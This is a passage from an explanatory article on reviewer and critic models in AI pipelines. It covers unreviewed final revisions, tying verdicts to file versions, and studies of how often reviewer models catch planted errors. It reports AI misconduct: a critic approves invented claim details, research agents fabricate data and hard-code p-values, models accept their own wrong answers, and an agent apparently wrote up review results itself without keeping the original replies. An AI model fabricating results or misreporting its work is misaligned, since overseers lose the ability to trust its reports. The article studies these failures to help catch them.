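The program can also release a rejected draft before the limit is reached. The critic returns a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1, and developers can choose a mode that ends the loop once the confidence reaches a threshold, 0.8 by default, regardless of the verdict. A critic in the guide's example reports 0.4 when it demands changes, so the number seems to measure confidence in the draft. If another critic reported confidence in its verdict instead, it could demand changes with a confidence of 0.95, and the program would release the draft.

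The approved claim in the guide's example also gives a length and position for the crack that nothing in the input supports. The customer's whole description is "broken windshield", plus the coordinates. The critic's feedback is to add a cost and, if the description has any, more detail about the crack. The second draft describes a crack about six inches long on the passenger side and gives a cost of $350, the midpoint of the range in the feedback. Both drafts leave the record's field for missing information empty, and the critic approves the second draft with a confidence of 0.95.

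These replies are examples from a manual, so they don't show how often real critics make this mistake. Confluent also offers the feature only as a preview for testing. Still, anyone who copies the example should add both a filter to the query and "don't invent details" to the critic's criteria.

### A last revision that nobody reviews

The order in which the developer lists the two agents determines whether the critic reads the final text. In the ADK sample, the critic runs first in each pass and the rewriter second. If the critic still objects on the last pass, the rewriter changes the draft once more and the loop ends, so no critic has read the final text. A shorter sketch in the same guide puts the writer first and the critic second, so the critic has read the final text but may have objected to it.

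The Japanese and English versions of Anthropic's guide have described the end of the loop differently. As of July 2026, the Japanese version, *アウトカムを定義する*, said that the agent might make one last revision after `max_iterations_reached`, with no further evaluation. The caller could then download files that differed from the ones the grader had judged. The current English version describes "one final acknowledgment turn", which most naturally means that the agent only acknowledges the result and the files are the ones the grader last evaluated.

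It is unclear whether the product changed or only its description did. The current guide also doesn't guarantee that the files stay unchanged during the acknowledgment. A cautious caller can save a copy when the last evaluation ends and compare it with the final download.

Files can also change after a pass. According to the guide, the user can continue the session as an ordinary conversation after the last evaluation. If the user then asks for a shorter summary and the agent edits the file, the earlier `satisfied` result applies only to the version before the edit.

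A last revision without a review is probably better on average than the draft the reviewer just rejected. Suppose 80% of the drafts that reach the limit are flawed, and revision fixes 35% of flawed drafts and breaks 5.4% of sound ones, as in Zhang's test of Llama-3.1-70B. The share of flawed drafts falls to 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.054, or about 53%, which is a large improvement but still far above the 20% threshold. The hospital could run one more review with a single call, and it might show whether a given report is flawed. A loop should therefore end with a review, even if no more revisions can follow.

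### Four kinds of unverified output

Output is unverified if a program releases or uses it although no reviewer passed that exact version. This can happen in four ways, and each calls for a different repair:

| Kind | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Never reviewed | The reviewer crashes, and the program carries on | Run the review |
| Rejected but released | Confluent returns a third draft after three objections | Hold the draft and read the objections |
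| Changed after review | ADK's rewriter edits the draft after the last critique | Review the new version |
| Built on replaced inputs | The hospital's charts still show 900 patients after the cleaner has restored the other 100 | Re-run the agent, then review its output |

A rejected draft comes with specific objections, which a person may decide are wrong or don't matter. The stale charts are easier to miss because the reviewer may have correctly approved them when the table contained 900 patients, and the chart file hasn't changed since.

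An output can be unapproved in several ways at once. If the hospital's report writer fixes a typo in a report that the reviewer rejected, and the charts are also out of date, the output needs new charts, a new report and a new review. A single "unapproved" flag would block its release but wouldn't show which repairs it needs.

### Tying a verdict to one version

A program can catch all four kinds if it keeps a record of every review and attaches each verdict to one version of the work. Jarmak proposes such a record for coding agents. It identifies the version under review, the code it builds on, the reviewer's version and settings, the time and the raw result. For the third report in the hospital's pipeline, it might look like this:

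| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Review number | 3 |
| Version reviewed | Fingerprint of the third report |
| Inputs | Fingerprints of the statistics and charts behind it |
| Reviewer | Model, instructions and rubric, with their versions |
| Time | When the review took place |
| Result | Rejected |
| Raw reply | The reviewer's full text |

Just before release, the program computes the fingerprint (a hash) of the file it is about to send and looks for an accepted review with the same fingerprint. It finds none if the report was never reviewed, was rejected, or was edited after it passed, since editing changes the fingerprint.

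To catch stale inputs, the program also has to check that the input fingerprints match the current statistics and charts, and that the statistics and charts come from the current table. Rosen and Rosen's run identities would help because each depends on all the upstream runs.

Jarmak allows three results: accepted, rejected and indeterminate. A review is indeterminate if nobody can show that it ran properly on the intended version, for instance because the reviewer received only part of the file. The program should then repeat the review, as it would after an unreadable reply. Each repeat gets its own record, so that a pass on the fourth attempt isn't mistaken for a pass on the first. Without those records, a program that repeats an unreliable review until it passes would gradually accumulate work that passed by luck.

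Flaky checks are common enough to matter. Jarmak cites a study by Ge and Zhang of automated software builds in 1,960 Java projects. Developers reran 3.2% of the builds without changing the code, and about 68% of those gave a different result. Developers presumably rerun the builds they distrust, so the rate for all builds must be much lower.

Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of record in EvidenceNet, which stamps each reading with its source, a fingerprint and a number that goes up after every successful change to the network. They prepared 27 sets of readings that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, contained a substituted record or dated from before a fault. A check of the content alone accepted all 27, while EvidenceNet rejected them all. A version without the language-model verifier made the same decisions, so ordinary code was enough to reject them.

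The records don't make the reviewer any better at judging content. In another test, the researchers altered 24 sets of readings in ways the fixed rules didn't cover, such as adding a later observation that contradicted an earlier one. Two verifiers, built on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted every altered set. A small program the researchers had written for those defects rejected all 24. The program wouldn't detect other defects, but a few lines of code are a better check than a reviewer model for a known defect, such as a patient count that doesn't match the hospital's file.

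Sometimes a person will decide to release a rejected report anyway. The program should store that decision separately, with the person's name and reason, and leave the reviewer's verdict unchanged. If it changes "rejected" to "accepted", nobody can later find out how often people overrule the reviewer, or whether the person or the reviewer turned out to be right.

Binding verdicts this strictly can be a nuisance. Under Jarmak's rule, a pass never carries over to another version, however small the difference. EvidenceNet discards every reading after any change to the network, including readings the change couldn't have affected. In the hospital's pipeline, adding a page number to an approved report would require another review. The simplest remedy is to finish the formatting before the reviewer sees the report, so that the approved file can go out unchanged.

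## How often reviewer models find planted errors

Tying a verdict to the exact version of a report records what the reviewer read, but not whether it would have noticed a mistake. That is hard to find out in ordinary use because nobody has a full list of the mistakes. Researchers therefore alter numbers or sentences in papers written by people, ask a model to review the altered papers, and count how many of the planted errors the reviews mention.

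A reviewer's detection rate is the share of planted errors it names. A reviewer that objected to every sentence would score 100%, so the rate needs to be read alongside a measure of false alarms. The two measures in use are the share of a reviewer's objections that are wrong and the share of sound documents it refuses to pass. Studies that measure false alarms at all tend to report the share of wrong objections, but the share of sound documents rejected matters more in a pipeline, because the program acts on the verdict. A reviewer can also name an error and still recommend acceptance, so that the error counts as found but is released anyway.

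### 357 errors in 30 papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 177 errors in 15 astrophysics preprints and 180 in 15 machine-learning preprints. They kept one clean copy of each paper and made three altered ones. Each altered copy usually contained four errors: a false statement about a cited paper, a wrong number, a mathematical mistake, and a general problem such as a contradiction between sections.

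The errors came in three grades. One subtle error changed the top of a range in an abstract from 0.34 to 0.35, while the body of the paper still gave 0.34. A blatant one turned 14 dwarf galaxies into 140, although a table in the paper listed 14. Twelve systems wrote reviews, and a panel of three models decided by majority whether each review had found each error. The table gives the detection rates for ten of the set-ups:

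| Reviewer | Instructions | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | Its own | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code | Detailed | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Code | One sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
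| PaperAudit-Bench detector | Its own | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | Its own | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Skepthical is the researchers' own system and combines models from three companies. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The last two rows show small open-weight models tuned for reviewing by their developers. They found almost nothing, even in machine learning, the field they were tuned on. Most of these rates have a margin of error of five to nine points. Skepthical's lead in astrophysics is statistically significant, but GPT-5.5's lead in machine learning is not.

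The panel probably counted slightly too many detections. One of the researchers judged all the reviews of one paper without seeing the panel's 132 decisions, and agreed with 127 of them. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected.

The type of error made a large difference:

| Reviewer and field | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
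| Skepthical, astrophysics | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (detailed), astrophysics | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% |
| Skepthical, machine learning | 53.3% | 91.1% | 77.8% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (detailed), machine learning | 57.8% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 84.4% |

Severity had a less consistent effect. The capable systems together found 54% of the subtle numerical errors in astrophysics and 72% of the blatant ones. But in the general category for machine learning, they found 71% of the subtle errors, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. The subtle errors in that category were minor ones such as typos, while the clear ones included methods that didn't match the results and references to evidence that didn't exist. The 45% rate is the most worrying for a pipeline that produces data analyses, and it would be obscured in an average that includes typos.

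Even the reviewers with the best detection rates miss many planted errors. Zubeldia and colleagues found that detections within a paper were roughly independent, so the rates for the four error types can be multiplied. For Skepthical in astrophysics, the chance of finding all four errors in a copy is 0.467 × 0.800 × 0.738 × 0.822, or about 23%. The chance of finding at least one is over 99%. If any finding triggered a revise verdict, Skepthical would send back nearly every altered paper, but about three quarters would still contain a planted error after the author fixed every error Skepthical listed.

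### What the better reviewers did differently

Much of the difference came from the instructions. The short version was one sentence asking for a referee report, while the detailed version was 978 lines long and told the model what to check and how. With the same model and tools, switching to the detailed version raised Claude Code's detection rate by 32 percentage points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning. In astrophysics, Claude Code wrote and ran 21 calculation scripts under the detailed instructions and none under the short ones. With the short instructions, it did worse than a single call to the same model without tools.

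Access to sources helped only when the system had to use them. Claude Code could have fetched the cited papers but never did. Skepthical picks out up to ten important claims that rest on a citation, downloads the cited papers, and has a model compare each claim with its source. It then looks for up to three more claims that seem suspicious. This gave it a 20-point lead over Claude Code on astrophysics citations but no lead on machine learning citations, probably because the models had already learned that literature. A well-read person could reject 14 of the 45 machine learning citation errors without opening the cited paper, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics.

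Skepthical checks numbers with ordinary code where it can. Two models from different companies separately list the statements to check, and the program keeps those that appear on both lists. A third model rereads each passage without seeing the number the others reported. If all three read the passage the same way, a fixed Python function does the arithmetic. This process identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors in Skepthical's astrophysics reviews. It missed the other nine because no model had selected those statements for checking. Choosing what to check was also the main weakness for citations.

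Skepthical costs $2.41 and takes about 24 minutes per paper, compared with about $0.55 and two minutes for a single model with the detailed instructions. GPT-5.5 found almost as many errors with a much simpler set-up, a 471-word prompt that named the kinds of error to look for and gave brief examples. It found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors and 76.1% of the machine-learning ones, and neither rate differs significantly from Skepthical's.

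### False alarms

The simpler set-up raised many more false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues had every system review the clean copies as well, and counted the share of its objections that were clearly wrong:

| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5, 471-word prompt | 17.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 8.7% | 9.2% |

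Skepthical's detection results alone give little reason to pay for it. Including false alarms strengthens the case, though these figures may make Skepthical look better than it is. Objections about mathematics accounted for half of the false alarms, and the researchers checked those objections with Skepthical's own mathematics module. A mistake that the module makes consistently could therefore appear in Skepthical's review and then pass the check. False alarms are also harder to judge than detections because there is no answer key, and the judges on the panel for general objections agreed with each other only moderately.

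A reviewer can withhold a pass from sound work even when few of its objections are wrong. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and about three were clearly wrong. Many of the others were presumably about real but minor faults in the original papers. A program that returned a revise verdict for any valid objection would probably have sent back almost all the clean papers. The developer therefore has to decide how serious an objection must be to block a pass, and the benchmark doesn't test that decision.

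### Errors made by deleting text

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The errors in the first version were so basic that the models found them immediately, and the test could not separate good reviewers from weaker ones. Litvak made it harder by removing text as well as altering it. One paper lost the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome, and another lost a statistical transformation that its analysis required.

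On the final version, the best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the 100 errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one of these, Litvak removed a paper's statements about pre-registration and about having reported every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the one that gave the result they wanted.

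A deletion may leave text that still reads well, whereas an altered number can clash with a table elsewhere in the paper. To notice a deletion, the reviewer has to know what a paper of this kind should contain and then look for it. Litvak cites *AbsenceBench*, a test in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when given both the original and the edited document. The hospital's missing patients are a similar problem, because a report on 900 patients contains no false sentence about the other 100.

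Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but the number of comments is a rough indication. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors, so roughly one comment in seven matched one. Reviewer3 made 125 comments, and about one in four matched. The other comments may well be right, since the original papers had faults of their own. Still, a reviewer that makes 51 comments on a paper has many more chances to hit a planted error than one that makes 12 or 13, and it leaves more comments for someone to read.

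### Why other studies report much lower rates

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on submissions to a machine-learning conference. When given an ordinary request for a review, the models found 12.1% of 145 planted errors. When also told to cross-check numbers, figures and references, they found 22.2%. Giving the models the submissions' figures made detection worse, and half of the reviews written without access to them described figures anyway.

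The models' scores would be useless for deciding which papers to pass. On a scale of 1 to 10, human reviewers had given clear rejects an average of 3.4 and clear accepts an average of 6.8. The models' averages were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group, including the rejects. Alharbi also had a model act as editor, reading the manuscript and both reviews before deciding whether to accept. It matched the conference's decision 60.6% of the time, as often as a rule that accepted any paper the models scored at least 6 on average.

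In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained a small model to read a paper section by section while keeping a log of claims to verify, open questions and findings. Each strength or weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log. The system found 27% of the planted logical errors in 115 papers, while the strongest competitor, which ran on a model about 50 times as large, found 21%. Some of the errors missing from ProReviewer's reviews were recorded in its log.

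In *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), models only had to list, in order, the passages of a paper most likely to contain a serious error. The planted errors were meant to undermine a main claim, and the researchers filtered out trivial ones. The planted error was in GPT-5's top three passages 19.2% of the time and in its top ten 39.1% of the time.

| Study | Reviewer | Errors found | What counted as finding one |
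|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Best of 12 systems in each field | 70.6% and 81.1% | The review identifies the error |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5 | 71% | A comment matches the error precisely |
| Xi and colleagues | GPT-5 | 19.2% or 39.1% | The passage is in the top three or top ten |
| Fang and colleagues | ProReviewer | 27% | The error is among the listed weaknesses |
| Alharbi | Two open-weight models | 12.1% or 22.2% | The review gives its place and nature |

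The choice of model alone can explain a gap this size. Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found five times as many errors in the astrophysics papers as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The models in Alharbi's study are considerably older and weaker than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 itself now has stronger successors, so the best rates are probably higher today.

Detection rates also depend on the mix of errors. In Alharbi's test, Pixtral-Large with the ordinary request found about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08. Neither model found any cases where the text reversed the direction of a trend. The same models would have scored much higher on a benchmark with more invalid statistical claims and fewer reversed trends. The scoring rule can also double a rate for the same output, as with GPT-5's two figures. A statement that "models find 70%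 of errors" therefore means little without the model, the instructions, the errors and the scoring rule.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Many people expect reviewers to work well because checking an answer seems easier than producing one. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a careful version of this argument in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. A 50-page proof is correct only if every step holds, but a single bad step is enough to show that it fails. They use the term "witness" for evidence that establishes an error and that a checker can verify from a short excerpt, such as a counterexample, a failing software test or an internal contradiction. A checker who could not have written the proof may still be able to verify a witness to an error in it.

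A verified witness proves that the answer is wrong, but the answer may still be wrong if this attempt to refute it finds no witness. Likewise, an answer that a reviewer passes may still be wrong.

Marro and colleagues tested the idea in mathematics with eight models that wrote questions, answered each other's questions and criticised the answers. The researchers treated the judgments of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as correct. By that standard, the share of correct answers ranged from 15.7% for the weakest model, GPT-3.5, to 99% for the strongest. But all eight models agreed with GPT-5.4 on 88% to 96% of critiques, and GPT-3.5 agreed on 95.3%.

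If most answers are correct, a critic that approves everything will agree with the truth most of the time, so an agreement rate doesn't measure how often a critic detects errors. GPT-3.5 may also have had easy answers to judge, since each model mainly judged answers to its own questions and only 8 of GPT-3.5's 44 questions survived the other models' criticism. The critics definitely missed some errors. In 160 of the 3,779 pairs of answers that had survived criticism, the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong and no critic had proved it. Hardly any of these 160 pairs came from two of the strongest models.

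The planted-error results don't refute the argument, because nobody measured whether the same models could have written the papers without mistakes. But they suggest that checking involves two tasks of very different difficulty. Confirming an error that someone has pointed out is usually easy, but finding one in a long document, with no hint that it exists, is often hard. Skepthical's code could do the arithmetic on any number it received, but it missed errors because no model had sent it the right number.

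Witnesses also help explain which errors reviewers find. A wrong number often has its witness in the same paper, and the best systems found 80% to 91% of wrong numbers. The witness for a false statement about a cited paper is usually in another document, and GPT-5.5 found only 18% of these statements in astrophysics without that document. A deleted sentence leaves no excerpt for a reviewer to cite, and deletions were the only errors that no system found in Litvak's test.

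### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested one review system on both kinds. To plant errors, they had a model map the claims in 257 AI papers and how those claims support each other, and then inserted 1,164 contradictions at different distances from a paper's main claims. Their system found over 70% of the contradictions in the main claims, and a smaller share as the distance grew. They counted an error as found if any of four reviews named it.

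The researchers took the real errors from preprints that had been withdrawn with a note explaining why. The same system named the error given in the note in 16% of cases, or 26% when the researchers also accepted a similar complaint. The other systems found between 5% and 18% of the errors under the looser rule.

The drop from 70% to 26% overstates the difference between planted and real errors. The withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and theoretical physics, while the planted errors were in AI papers. Some withdrawal notes are also vague. One gives no detail beyond a flawed lemma, and under the strict rule the system got no credit for questioning that lemma. The errors in the withdrawn papers may also be unusually hard to find, since the authors had missed them before posting.

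There are still good reasons to think that planted errors are easier to find than real ones. Human raters who read 50 of the planted contradictions found that 34% didn't fit the sentences around them, although only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. More importantly, whoever plants an error usually changes one place and leaves the correct information elsewhere. In one paper, the abstract was changed to 140 galaxies, but the table still had 14. An author who really miscounted the galaxies would probably have written the wrong number in both. Alharbi deliberately kept the contradicting evidence so that a reviewer could detect each error. This makes the scoring fair but excludes documents that are consistently wrong.

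Models can find a real flaw when the prompt tells them what to look for. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, gave six models a published paper that reported 99% accuracy at recognising gestures. The data came from only six people, and the researchers had apparently split it at random, so the same people appeared in both the training and test data. All six models identified the problem, but the prompt had asked whether the results were free from exactly this kind of leak, and the test covered only one paper.

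The frequency of each kind of error in real papers is also unknown. Litvak spread the planted errors across many categories, but if deletions and other omissions are the most common real errors, a reviewer that found 71% of the planted errors could miss most of the real ones.

A developer can get a more useful figure by planting errors where the pipeline's own mistakes would start. For the hospital, that means deleting 100 patients from the cleaner's table and producing the statistics, charts and report from the shortened table, so that all the numbers agree. Changing 1,000 to 900 in one sentence of the finished report would be much less work, but it would test whether the reviewer can spot a contradiction, which the hospital's real error doesn't produce.

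## Whether reviewer models catch flaws in analyses made by models

In the hospital's pipeline, language models wrote everything the reviewer reads. People who misunderstand a statistical test often describe it awkwardly, which gives readers a reason to read more carefully, but a model can write just as smoothly about a test it ran wrongly or never ran as about one it ran correctly.

A model may invent the evidence for its analysis. *VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) describes a system whose agents test medical hypotheses on collections of scans. The failures it counts include cases where agents made up data or typed a p-value into the code instead of calculating it. A reviewer who sees only the finished report can't tell a typed p-value from a calculated one. The paper also cites an independent evaluation of several research-agent frameworks, in which no framework completed a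 full research cycle and agents frequently hallucinated results.

VERITAS makes such inventions easier to find, but only if the reviewer opens the files it keeps. Its agents can reach the data only through a restricted interface, and the system saves the code behind every result so that someone can rerun it. In 86.6% of runs, the output included the effect size, confidence interval, p-value and sample sizes that a checker needs.

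Running the code again doesn't help if the writer and the reviewer share a misunderstanding. Suppose the model cleaning the hospital's data deleted every row with a blank because it had learned from thousands of examples that do the same. A reviewer that learned from those examples might see the deletion in the code and consider it normal.

### Independence of context and of model

Developers usually try to give a reviewer one of two kinds of independence, which Song (2026) defines in *When Does a Second Model Help?* A reviewer has context independence if it can't see the conversation that produced the work. Its findings then depend only on the work, P(findings | artifact), rather than on both the work and the transcript G, P(findings | artifact, G). A reviewer has model independence if it is a different model from the writer, typically from another company, though the two models may still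 share training data or make the same mistakes.

The grader in Nowicki and Bhat's tutorial, a fresh copy of the writer's model, had only the first kind.

Hiding the conversation keeps the reviewer from reading the writer's reasons for thinking the work is good, which might persuade it, but also hides the record of what the writer did. If the cleaner's transcript includes the line of code that dropped 100 patients, a reviewer who sees only the final report has no chance to notice it.

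### A fresh session or a different model

Song tested both kinds of independence on 30 pieces of work by a model, Claude Opus 4.6 according to the run logs. Ten were Python code, ten were technical tutorials and ten were presentation scripts, all in Korean. The same model then planted five errors in each: a false fact, an internal contradiction, a failure to handle the conditions of use, a missing way to recover from a failure, and a missing function. Song ran each of ten review set-ups three times on every piece, for 900 sessions in total.

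A program compared each reviewer's findings with the list of 150 planted errors. The table shows results for seven of the ten set-ups. F1 combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

| Reviewer | What it saw | Errors found | Findings that matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | The request and the work | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3 |
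| GPT-5.4 | The work only | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The work only | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session | The work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6 |
| Opus 4.6, same session | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The request and the work | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0 |
| Opus 4.6, second review in the same session | The whole conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7 |

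A fresh session alone raised F1 by only 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.26), and the reviewer in the fresh session found slightly fewer errors than the one that could see the conversation. An earlier preprint by Song had reported an advantage for fresh sessions. Most of that advantage disappeared when Song tested all the usable runs instead of only the first.

No single reviewer from another company was significantly better than the fresh session. The only significant difference was that a second review in the same session did worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest model in the test, scored below the writer reviewing its own work, so the independence gained by switching to a weaker reviewer does not seem to justify the loss in quality.

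Combining reviews from two different models gave the clearest benefit. In the first run, fresh Opus 4.6 sessions found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Of these, 35 were the same, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh Opus 4.6 reviews of each piece together found 64 (42.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points is significant (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0).

The pair still found fewer errors than the 64% or so expected if each review had found its errors independently of the other (0.373 + 0.427 − 0.373 × 0.427). Some errors are probably hard for every model. Song also cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the errors of larger and more accurate models were more alike.

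The 14-point gain could have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, not from using two different models. Pairing it with Opus 4.6 would raise the total even if the two models had the same blind spots. On the 29 pieces of work where all the sessions succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a developer with one strong reviewer and one weaker one should use the weaker one for the second review instead of running the stronger one twice.

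The type of material under review also seems to matter. On tutorials, all six set-ups with another company's model scored higher than all four with the writer's own model, with best scores of 42.1 and 24.5 respectively. On code, the fresh Opus 4.6 session scored highest at 40.7, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 37.2. Song did not test these differences for significance. Based on these scores, the hospital might have another company's model review the written report and a model from the cleaner's own family review the cleaner's code.

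A reviewer from another company also makes its own mistakes. Of 1,995 findings by these reviewers that matched no planted error, a keyword search attributed 187 to the reviewer's own training. In 136 of those, the reviewer objected that a feature or tool did not exist. A pipeline that acts on such a finding will remove something correct.

### How far to trust these figures

Song discloses that Claude Code ran the 360 sessions in which Opus 4.6 reviewed its own work, then wrote up the results without keeping the original replies. In one run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song couldn't confirm that these were unedited output from a review and excluded the run. The other same-model records have no known fault, but nobody can check them. The 42.7% comes from 60 of those sessions, two for each piece of work, so the doubt affects the main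 comparison.

The scoring may also have favoured the mixed pair. The program looked for Korean keywords from the answer key, but 20 of the 30 fresh Opus 4.6 reviews in the first run were in English, so a correct finding could count as a miss. The comparison also uses one of the better runs, although the other runs give a similar gap. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and same-model pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%.

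The method partly explains the low scores in the table. Opus 4.6 presumably made some mistakes that nobody planted, and when a reviewer found one, the finding was counted as a false alarm. The program could also credit a finding that named the right line but the wrong problem.

The largest limitation for the hospital is that Opus 4.6 added the errors to its own work on request, knowing the correct version. A model may find it much harder to catch errors it made while believing it was right.

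### Why models accept their own mistakes

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, studied mistakes of that kind. They took medical images from five datasets and asked six small open-weight models questions about them, such as which side of the body a finding is on. Each model first answered the questions. Then the same model saw the image, question and proposed answer in a fresh context and judged whether the answer was correct.

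On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. They misjudged 48.5% of all answers, right and wrong, so their verdicts were hardly better than random guessing. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the model was more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

A model that accepts almost any answer would produce the same result without favouring itself. To separate leniency from self-preference, Jin and colleagues had every model judge wrong answers from all six models, without telling it which model had written them. They then estimated how much higher the odds of accepting a wrong answer were when it was the model's own, adjusting for differences in how lenient the models were and how convincing their errors were. All six favoured their own errors, with odds ratios between 2.32 and 8.53.

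Suppose a model accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. With an odds ratio of 2.32, the odds that it accepts its own wrong answers are 1.5 × 2.32 = 3.48, so it accepts 78% of them. With an odds ratio of 8.53, it accepts 93%.

Much of this result arises because the model misreads the image in the same way each time. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, it gave the same answer or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. Giving the model a fresh context or hiding the author's name doesn't help with this. Self-preference may also contribute, since other researchers have found that models favour their own text when they act as judges.

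Looking more closely at the image was not enough either. Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar one from the same dataset and kept everything else the same. The models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones. The two figures should have been much further apart if the models had relied on details in the image when accepting right answers but not when accepting wrong ones.

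### Turning an answer into something to measure

What worked better was to break the problem down until the model had something small to check. Jin and colleagues' method, MirageCheck, applies to answers the model has already accepted and has three steps:

1. The model solves the problem again without seeing the accepted answer. If it gets a different answer, it writes a neutral question about whatever in the image would distinguish the two.
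2. In a new context, the model sees only the image and that question, and records what it observes.
3. The program shows the recorded observation next to the two answers in random order, and the model says which one the observation supports. If it supports the rival, the program withdraws the acceptance.

The second answer only helps to decide what to measure and never counts as a vote against the first. In a preliminary test of the idea, the check withdrew 23.9% of the wrong acceptances (2,809) and 12.1% of the right ones (1,064). The full method accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best alternative that also judged without seeing the proposed answer.

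The hospital could use the same idea. If one answer is 900 patients and another is 1,000, a count of the rows in the original file shows which is right. But the reviewer has to start from the original file to get the second answer, because recalculating everything from the cleaner's table would give 900 again and leave no disagreement to investigate.

A reviewer that shares the writer's mistakes is particularly harmful in a revision loop. Jin and colleagues had each model judge and revise its own answers for five turns. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right.

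The strongest models of late 2026 should do much better than these six, which were small and have particular difficulty with medical images. On general images, five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often. So the 71% is a poor guide to how a frontier model would review a statistical report, but the way the errors repeat doesn't depend on the subject being medical.

### Agents that can run tests

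An agent that checks code or files has an advantage over a model that looks at a picture again, because it can run something and see what happens. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by running ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. For each run, other models found the point where the agent first had a complete solution and classified what the agent concluded from its later checks. The researchers then replayed the commands up to that point and ran the benchmark's official test to find out whether that solution was correct.

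| Question | Average of ten agents |
|---|---|
| How often did the agent check a complete solution? | 99.53% |
| How often did it detect that a wrong solution was wrong? | 61.43% |
| When it reported an error, how often was there one? | 92.65% |
| How often did it pass a right solution? | 90.25% |
| When it found no error, how often was the solution right? | 51.52% |
| How often did it repair an error it had detected? | 49.36% |

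An error report from these agents was worth taking seriously, but when they reported no errors, the solution was correct only about half the time. The agents did distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, passing nine in ten of the correct ones and fewer than four in ten of the wrong ones. But the share of passed solutions that were correct also depends on how many were correct to begin with, and the figures are consistent only if that was roughly 31%. Because most solutions were wrong, nearly as many wrong solutions passed as correct ones.

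Continuing to work after their first solution raised the agents' share of correct solutions by an average of 25.4 percentage points by the end of the run. Agents differed most in how often they repaired the errors they had detected. The weakest agent repaired 24% of them and the strongest 76%, and the repair rate correlated almost perfectly with agents' final scores (r = 0.98, across ten agents).

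Luo and colleagues also found a way to teach small models to check and repair their own work. Usually, a small model learns from a stronger model's complete demonstrations, which show it how to check the stronger model's mistakes rather than the different ones it makes itself. Luo and colleagues instead had the small model produce a solution and the stronger model check and repair it. Training three small models on only the stronger model's part raised their scores on the benchmark by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points, which was 4.49 to 8.61 points more than training on complete demonstrations. The advantage seems to come from practice on the mistakes a model will actually have to catch, which is also a reason to test the hospital's reviewer on errors from its own pipeline.

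### Sound methods and opposite conclusions

Each of the flaws discussed so far could be checked against a right answer. An analysis can also mislead without containing a mistake that a reviewer could point to, when the analyst tried many reasonable methods and reported only the one that gave the preferred result.

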